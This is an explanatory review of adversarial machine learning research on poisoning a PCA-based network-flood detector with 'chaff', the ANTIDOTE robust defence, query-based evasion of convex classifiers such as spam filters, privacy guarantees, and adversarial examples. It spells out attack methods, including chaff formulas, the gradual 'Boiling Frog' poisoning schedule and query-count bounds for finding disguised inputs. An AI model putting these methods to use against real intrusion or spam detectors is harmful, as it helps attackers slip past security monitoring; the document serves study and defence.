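Suppose a network had only two links, whose traffic rose and fell together. On a graph of one against the other, the measurements would lie close to a diagonal line, which PCA would fit. A flood on one link alone would land far from that line. But if an attacker had sent irregular bursts over that link during training, the points would spread out along its axis and the line would tilt towards it. The same flood would then land closer to the line and leave a smaller remainder.

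### Chaff

The attacker in this study controls a router or some of the computers at one site and plans to flood a victim through one flow. Beforehand, he sends extra traffic, which the group called chaff, along the same flow. He can add traffic but cannot delay or delete other people's traffic or falsify the measurements. The group compared attackers with three levels of knowledge.

An uninformed attacker knows nothing about current traffic. In each time interval he decides at random whether to send a fixed amount of chaff.

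A locally informed attacker can see the volume on the link where his traffic enters. He sends

a(t) = (max{0, x(t) − α})^θ

where x(t) is the current volume, α is usually its average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. He sends nothing when traffic is below average and more the further it rises above. His chaff raises the existing peaks, which increases the variance without adding traffic during the quiet periods.

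A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody has these powers, but the case indicates how much damage the method could do. The largest flows have the most influence on the directions PCA finds, but when the group solved an approximate version of the attacker's problem, the best strategy put all the chaff on the flow he intended to attack. The local attacker already does this, so his main disadvantage is that he cannot time his chaff as well.

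The experiments used traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites, 15 links and 144 flows. The group trained the detector on one week of five-minute measurements, with chaff added, and tested it on the next week. They simulated one flood per flow in each five-minute interval of the test week, about 290,000 floods in all. They mainly measured the miss rate, the share of these floods that raised no alarm.

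In the 2008 paper, the detector missed 4 percent of floods after training on clean data. Under the locally informed scheme, the miss rate doubled when chaff raised average traffic on the poisoned links by 4 percent, and it reached 24 percent when chaff raised traffic by 10 percent. Giving PCA more directions did not help. In the later experiments, the detector missed 3.67 percent of floods after training on clean data. With 10 percent more traffic, the local scheme raised the miss rate to 28 percent and the global scheme raised it to 38 percent.

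The group chose the two weeks in which the detector worked best, so an unusually poor period for the detector does not explain these results. Other choices make the results harder to apply to real attacks. Every simulated flood had the same volume, whatever the normal size of the flow. Each also filled a single five-minute interval, whereas a longer flood would have to go undetected in several consecutive intervals. The recordings did not identify the real anomalies, so the group had to estimate false positives by counting alarms at times when traffic was close to a smooth forecast.

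Even so, poisoning made the detector much easier to evade. Before poisoning, only two flows, which connected Chicago and Los Angeles, were highly vulnerable. Afterwards, an attacker had a fair chance of getting a flood past the detector on an average flow. The operator could not fix this by moving the threshold, because with 20 percent more traffic, the detector's trade-off between missed floods and false positives was close to that of random guessing.

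### Boiling Frog

A sudden 10 percent rise in traffic might attract attention, so the group's "Boiling Frog" attack, named after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water, spreads the chaff over several weeks. Each week the detector retrains on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged. The attacker starts with a little chaff and increases it by a fixed percentage each week. Some of it gets through and slightly shifts what the detector treats as normal, which makes the next week's chaff look less unusual. The attack applies the gradual strategy used against the sphere in a more realistic setting.

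When chaff increased traffic on the poisoned links by 5 percent a week, the miss rate reached 50 percent after three weeks. Poisoning for a single week required about 18 percent more traffic to reach the same rate. At 15 percent a week, the miss rate passed 70 percent in three weeks. The detector removed only about 5 percent of the chaff under the slower schedules. Under the fastest schedule it removed a lot at first, but after a month the training had distorted it so much that it removed no more than under the slower ones.

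These results come from simulated traffic, which the group generated by fitting daily and weekly cycles to the Abilene data and adding noise and occasional anomalies. They could not use the real recordings because Abilene's traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. Nelson argued that stable traffic is the easiest case for PCA, so a weakness there probably extends to real networks. But the detector's poor performance on the real recordings also raises doubts about how useful it was. In 2007, Ringberg and colleagues had found that it was sensitive to the number of directions used and that ordinary routing failures could contaminate its training data.

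### Replacing the variance

The group's defence, ANTIDOTE, comes from robust statistics, a branch of statistics that looks for methods whose results change little when a small part of the data is corrupted. Variance is a poor measure in this respect because it squares each point's distance from the average, which gives extreme points enormous weight. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation instead:

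MAD = median of | rᵢ − median(r) |

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.6 and the MAD is 1. If the 5 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to 43.6, while the MAD is still 1. An attacker has to control half the data to push the MAD as far as he likes, and no measure of spread requires him to control a larger share.

The first part of ANTIDOTE is PCA-GRID, an algorithm that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. It looks for the directions in which the data have the largest MAD. Ordinary PCA can calculate its directions exactly, but there is no efficient exact method for the MAD, so PCA-GRID uses a search. It starts with one direction, tries a range of angles between that direction and each axis in turn, and keeps whichever gives the greatest spread. It then repeats the search over narrower angles. After finding a direction, it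 removes the data's component along it and looks for the next. It also measures from a robust centre, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements.

The second part of ANTIDOTE is a new alarm threshold. The original threshold assumed that the remainders followed a normal distribution, but very large remainders were more common than that in the Abilene data. With PCA-GRID, the old threshold was far too low and would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which makes large values more likely, and sets the threshold at one of its high percentiles. It estimates the distribution's centre and width from the median and the MAD, so a few extreme remainders in the training data cannot raise the threshold much.

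For any given amount of locally informed chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original PCA detector. When chaff increased traffic by 10 percent, ANTIDOTE's trade-off between misses and false positives stayed close to ideal. It did slightly worse than PCA on clean data, but better when chaff added 5 percent to the traffic. It also did better on most individual flows, and both detectors performed very well on the flows where PCA did better.

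ANTIDOTE also did well against the Boiling Frog attack. When the chaff increased by 1 or 2 percent a week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20 percent of floods after ten weeks, while PCA missed more than half at the 2 percent rate. Faster increases worked against ANTIDOTE for a few weeks but then became less effective, because it flagged more of the growing chaff as abnormal and removed it before retraining. PCA, by contrast, had become more tolerant of the chaff.

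### How far the defence extends

ANTIDOTE depends on most of the training data being clean. The uninformed scheme did at least as well against it as the more sophisticated ones, although its effect was still modest. Nelson's explanation is that random chaff shifts roughly half of the measurements by the same amount, so no method can easily tell which half is normal. The MAD's guarantee also stops holding once half of the data is contaminated. Below that share, it rules out only unlimited distortion, and a moderate distortion may be enough for an attacker.

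The experiments also covered only one compromised site and floods from a single source. Nelson expected attackers working from several sites to do more damage, but left testing this to future work.

When Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines in 2012, they wrote that earlier poisoning studies covered only simple anomaly detectors, and cited the sphere model, ANTIDOTE and Kloft and Laskov's paper. Some later researchers studied neural networks. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* compared a network trained to reconstruct normal traffic with a PCA-based classifier from 2003. It cited ANTIDOTE but wrongly described it as a set of feature transformations. ANTIDOTE changes how the detector measures spread and sets its threshold.

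The group designed the chaff in their original tests to defeat PCA, and this is the tests' most important gap. The globally informed scheme worked best against PCA but worst against ANTIDOTE, probably because it aimed to increase variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use. The group assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, and an attacker who knew ANTIDOTE would design chaff to increase the MAD instead. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a chapter of their 2019 book, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues still described ANTIDOTE as resilient to poisoning. Nelson had been more careful in 2010, when he thought it unlikely that any poisoning could completely defeat ANTIDOTE but listed the worst-case attack against it as an open problem.

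## Evading a classifier by querying it, and the later work on neural networks

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still send inputs to the trained classifier and see which ones it accepts. For example, a spammer can open an account with a public email service and send test messages to himself. In 2005 Lowd and Meek asked how many such queries an attacker needs to disguise a harmful input while changing it little. Nelson, Rubinstein, Joseph and colleagues gave a more general answer in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), and extended it to other ways of measuring the change in a longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010).

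### The cheapest disguise

In this problem every input is a list of D numbers, called features. The attacker has an ideal input, x^A, which the classifier flags, and he knows of one other input that it accepts. He does not know the classifier itself, but he can get its answer on any input he likes. Changing x^A costs him something, because a disguised attack does less of what he wanted. The group mostly measured this cost as a weighted sum of the changes:

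A(x) = Σ c_d |x_d − x_d^A|

Here c_d is the cost of changing feature d by one unit. In a spam message, the link to the seller's website would have a high c_d, since the message is useless without it.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost at which the classifier accepts an input (strictly, the greatest lower bound on such costs). Near-optimal evasion means finding an accepted input whose cost is at most 1 + e times this minimum. If e is 0.1, the cost can be at most 10 percent above the minimum. Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and flag totals above a threshold. Their method reconstructs the classifier's boundary and then uses it to find the lowest-cost input that the classifier accepts.

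Nelson and colleagues studied a larger family, the convex-inducing classifiers. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the inputs it flags or the inputs it accepts form a convex set. For a linear filter, both sets are convex because the boundary is flat. The group's spherical anomaly detector also qualifies because it accepts the inside of a sphere, although the region it flags is not convex. The attacker's task is much easier when the flagged region is convex.

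### Testing the corners

With two features, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around x^A. With D features, the shape has 2D corners, each reached by raising or lowering a single feature until the cost is C. Every other input in the shape is a weighted average of the corners, so if the flagged region is convex and contains all the corners, it contains the whole shape, and no disguise costs C or less. If the classifier accepts any corner, the attacker has a disguise that costs C.

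Suppose a filter doubles the first feature, adds the second and flags any total of 20 or more. The attacker's ideal input is (10, 10), which scores 30, and he wants to keep the total change to its two features as small as possible. For a total change of 4, the corners are (6, 10), (14, 10), (10, 6) and (10, 14). They score 22, 38, 26 and 34, so the filter flags them all and 4 is too low. For a total change of 6, the corner (4, 10) scores 18 and gets through. The true minimum is 5.

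The attacker can home in on the minimum with a binary search:

1. He starts with a cost that he knows is too low, C⁺, and one that he knows is enough, C⁻.
2. He tests the corners at an intermediate cost, √(C⁺C⁻).
3. If the classifier flags them all, this cost becomes the new C⁺. If it accepts one, he keeps that corner and the cost becomes the new C⁻.
4. He stops when C⁻ is at most 1 + e times C⁺.

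Each round replaces the ratio of the two costs with its square root, so the number of rounds is

L = ⌈ log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + e) ) ⌉

Suppose there are 100 features, C⁻ is initially 1,024 times C⁺, and the attacker wants to get within 10 percent of the minimum. The ratio falls from 1,024 to 32, 5.7, 2.4, 1.5, 1.24, 1.11 and finally 1.06, which takes 7 rounds. Each round tests at most 200 corners, so he needs at most 1,400 queries. If the initial ratio were about a million, he would need only one more round.

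For a linear filter, the accepted input that the attacker already knows shows him which way to move each feature. This can halve the number of corners and bring the limit down to 700 queries. Nelson and colleagues also designed a mixed search, which follows one direction for several steps before checking the others. It needs at most

L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D

queries. That comes to 1,407 in the example, so the mixed search has no advantage there. It helps an attacker who wants more precision. Getting within 0.02 percent of the minimum would take 16 rounds, with a limit of 3,200 queries for the basic method and 1,816 for the mixed one.

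No method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, which is 100 in the example. An attacker who has made fewer than D queries has left some direction unexplored, and a disguise that requires much less change might lie in that direction. The results of his queries so far would be the same whether or not such a disguise exists.

These searches leave most of the boundary unknown. Luis Rademacher and Navin Goyal proved in 2009 that reconstructing a convex region in general takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with D. But the attacker only needs one input, close to the one he would ideally send, that every classifier consistent with the answers would accept. Those classifiers can disagree about nearly everything else. This weakens the idea, which the group had suggested in 2006, of protecting a classifier by hiding its boundary, because a boundary that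 is practically impossible to reconstruct can still be easy to evade.

### Harder cases

When the accepted region is the convex one, testing the diamond's corners is not enough, because the region may touch the diamond between them. For this case Nelson and colleagues adapted a randomised algorithm by Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala. The attacker samples points from the accepted region by random walk. If one of them is close enough to his original attack, he stops. Otherwise he cuts the region through the middle of the sample, discards the side that cannot contain a closer point, and samples again. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the region's volume.

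The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. This is polynomial, so it counts as efficient in theory, but for 100 features it suggests about ten billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The spherical detector and the PCA detector of network floods both fall under this case. An attacker who knew that the boundary was a sphere could use far fewer queries by estimating its centre and radius, so the high count reflects the method's generality more than the safety of those detectors.

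The measure of cost also matters. Suppose the flagged region is convex again, but the attacker's cost is Euclidean, meaning the straight-line distance from x^A. The inputs within his budget now form a round ball, and a diamond with its corners on the surface leaves most of the ball uncovered. Filling the gaps takes exponentially many more test points. Nelson and colleagues proved that every method needs at least

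[ (1 + e)² / ((1 + e)² − 1) ]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 100 features, the formula gives:

| Cost the attacker will accept | Minimum queries in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times the lowest possible | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| 1.5 times | 3 × 10¹² |
| 2 times | 1.3 million |
| 3 times | about 320 |

The protection disappears quickly as the attacker accepts results further from the minimum. In the bottom row, this theorem no longer rules out success with 320 queries, though it doesn't prove that 320 are enough. If the attacker accepts slightly more than ten times the minimum, the ordinary corner search works again.

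### What a real attacker would face

The analysis assumes a fixed classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. It also assumes the attacker can query any combination of feature values. But a spammer has to send actual emails, and it can be hard or even impossible to write one that produces a particular combination. The method also tends to produce strange disguises, since each corner changes one feature by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged. SpamBayes records only whether a word is present, so a spammer can't keep increasing the value of a single word's feature.

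The queries could also reveal the attacker's intentions to a defender who saw them, because they all radiate from the input he wants to send. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote but wrote that "our goal is not to design real attacks". They wanted to analyse the best possible attack to understand a classifier's weaknesses, so secrecy did not matter. Ignoring secrecy is reasonable for the lower bounds, which apply to any attacker who works by queries. The upper bounds are less informative about practice, because a real attacker lacks some of the powers they assume.

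The group left several questions open, including whether an attacker could still succeed against a system that keeps learning while he queries it. Joseph and four colleagues described further variants of the problem in a position paper, *Classifier evasion* (2011).

### The 2011 review

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the group's work on poisoning and evasion. It grew out of an invited talk by Tygar, so it reflects the group's position more than Joseph's own.

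Huang and colleagues were more critical of the theory of evasion than the original papers had been. In the worst case, near-optimal evasion needs at least one query per feature, even against a linear filter. That is too many for a spam filter that may use hundreds of thousands of words as features. A real attacker also doesn't need to get close to the minimum cost and can stop at the first disguise he finds acceptable. Huang and colleagues therefore suggested asking how far an attacker can reduce his cost with a fixed number of queries. This is a better question for a defender, who can often limit queries but can rarely know what cost the attacker will accept.

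They knew of no proven defence against evasion, but thought it promising to randomise the classifier, or to detect suspicious queries and return misleading answers. Biggio and colleagues had found in 2010 that combining several classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data or features, made a spam filter more robust under attack. But nobody had shown that combining classifiers forced an attacker to make more queries.

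The review also distinguished two kinds of limit on an attacker who corrupts data. In the insertion model, the attacker can add only a few examples but can write them however he likes, as in the attacks on SpamBayes. In the alteration model, he can change many examples but only to a limited degree, as when he adds chaff to network traffic. The review went back to the 2006 definitions of availability and exploratory attacks.

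The main addition to the classification was the missing third type of security violation, privacy. The group's chosen standard was differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork had introduced in 2006. It requires a system M that publishes results from a database to add enough randomness that

log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

for every possible result t and every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent. Even an attacker who knows all the other records, or chose them himself, can learn very little about that person from a limited number of results.

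Rubinstein and three colleagues, not including Joseph, had applied this standard to support vector machines by adding random noise to the weights of the trained classifier before releasing it. More noise gives more privacy but makes the released classifier agree less well with the original. They also proved that no method can achieve some combinations of privacy and accuracy.

Randomness was therefore proven to help protect privacy. The review reported few positive results for using it against integrity or availability attacks, though the group had long suspected it could help there too.

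### The 2019 book

Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar collected this work in a book, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019). It has chapters on the sphere, SpamBayes and the PCA detector, followed by one on privacy and one on near-optimal evasion. The privacy chapter covers the support vector machine results in detail, including a second method that adds noise to the learning procedure instead of to the finished classifier.

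In the opening chapter, *Introduction*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) concluded from the lower bounds that a learning system must use classifiers of a certain complexity, or a determined attacker may be able to evade it. They described the privacy of training data as a special case of the same problem, since in both cases an attacker extracts information by probing.

The book has little on deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations and had become the dominant kind of classifier by the time the book appeared. The index lists them on only two pages outside the glossary, both in the chapter that sets out the general framework, while support vector machines have their own chapter. Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory nevertheless says in an endorsement that the book analyses newly discovered weaknesses in deep learning.

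### Adversarial examples

Deep networks don't fit easily with the lesson about complexity, because they are far more complex than a linear filter but also easy to fool. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and the discovery drew many people into the field.

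Many researchers studying attacks on neural networks dated the field to 2014. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, called this a misconception and dated it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues published their work on spam filters, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek. They credited the Berkeley group's 2006 paper with a broader view of the problem, since it classified attacks on both training and finished classifiers. Biggio had a stake in the question because he and his colleagues had published a similar attack on neural networks in 2013, but the publication dates support him.

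Biggio and Roli described the two findings as a parallel discovery from different starting points. Biggio's group wanted to evade spam and malware detectors, while Szegedy's was trying to understand what networks had learned and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification. The researchers in Szegedy's group expected the change to be visible, for instance in the shape of the object or the background, and were surprised when it was not.

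Both groups used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each feature affects the classifier's output. An attacker who knows the network can calculate the gradient instead of searching for the boundary by trial and error. Without that knowledge, an attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, because inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too. The attacker may then need few queries or none, a case that the theory of near-optimal evasion does not cover.

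Testing with weak attacks can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025 percent of the malicious files, and they suggested that the boundary's complexity protected the detector. Biggio and colleagues then showed that gradient-based attacks could evade classifiers of this type, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to defeat similar PDF detectors. The complexity had protected the detector only from an attack suited to simpler classifiers. The same objection applies to the tests of ANTIDOTE, because they used chaff that the group had designed to defeat a different detector.

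Biggio and Roli also argued against treating the smallest successful change as the main measure of security. An attacker may prefer to make the largest change he can, so that the classifier accepts the input with high confidence. They recommended plotting accuracy against attacks of increasing strength. They ran one such test on the vision system of a humanoid robot, which recognised 28 objects, using a defence that rejected inputs unlike the training data. The defence helped against small changes but caused a few extra errors when there was no attack. It failed against larger changes because the network's internal description of a detergent bottle came to match that of a cup, even though the picture still looked nothing like a cup.

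Randomized smoothing and formal verification now give defenders proven guarantees that they lacked in 2011. A typical attack still takes few queries, however, fewer than 1,000 according to NIST. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and near-optimal evasion could take at least that many queries in the worst case. The two figures are compatible because attacks only have to find a change small enough to be useful, and the networks they face need not be the worst case.
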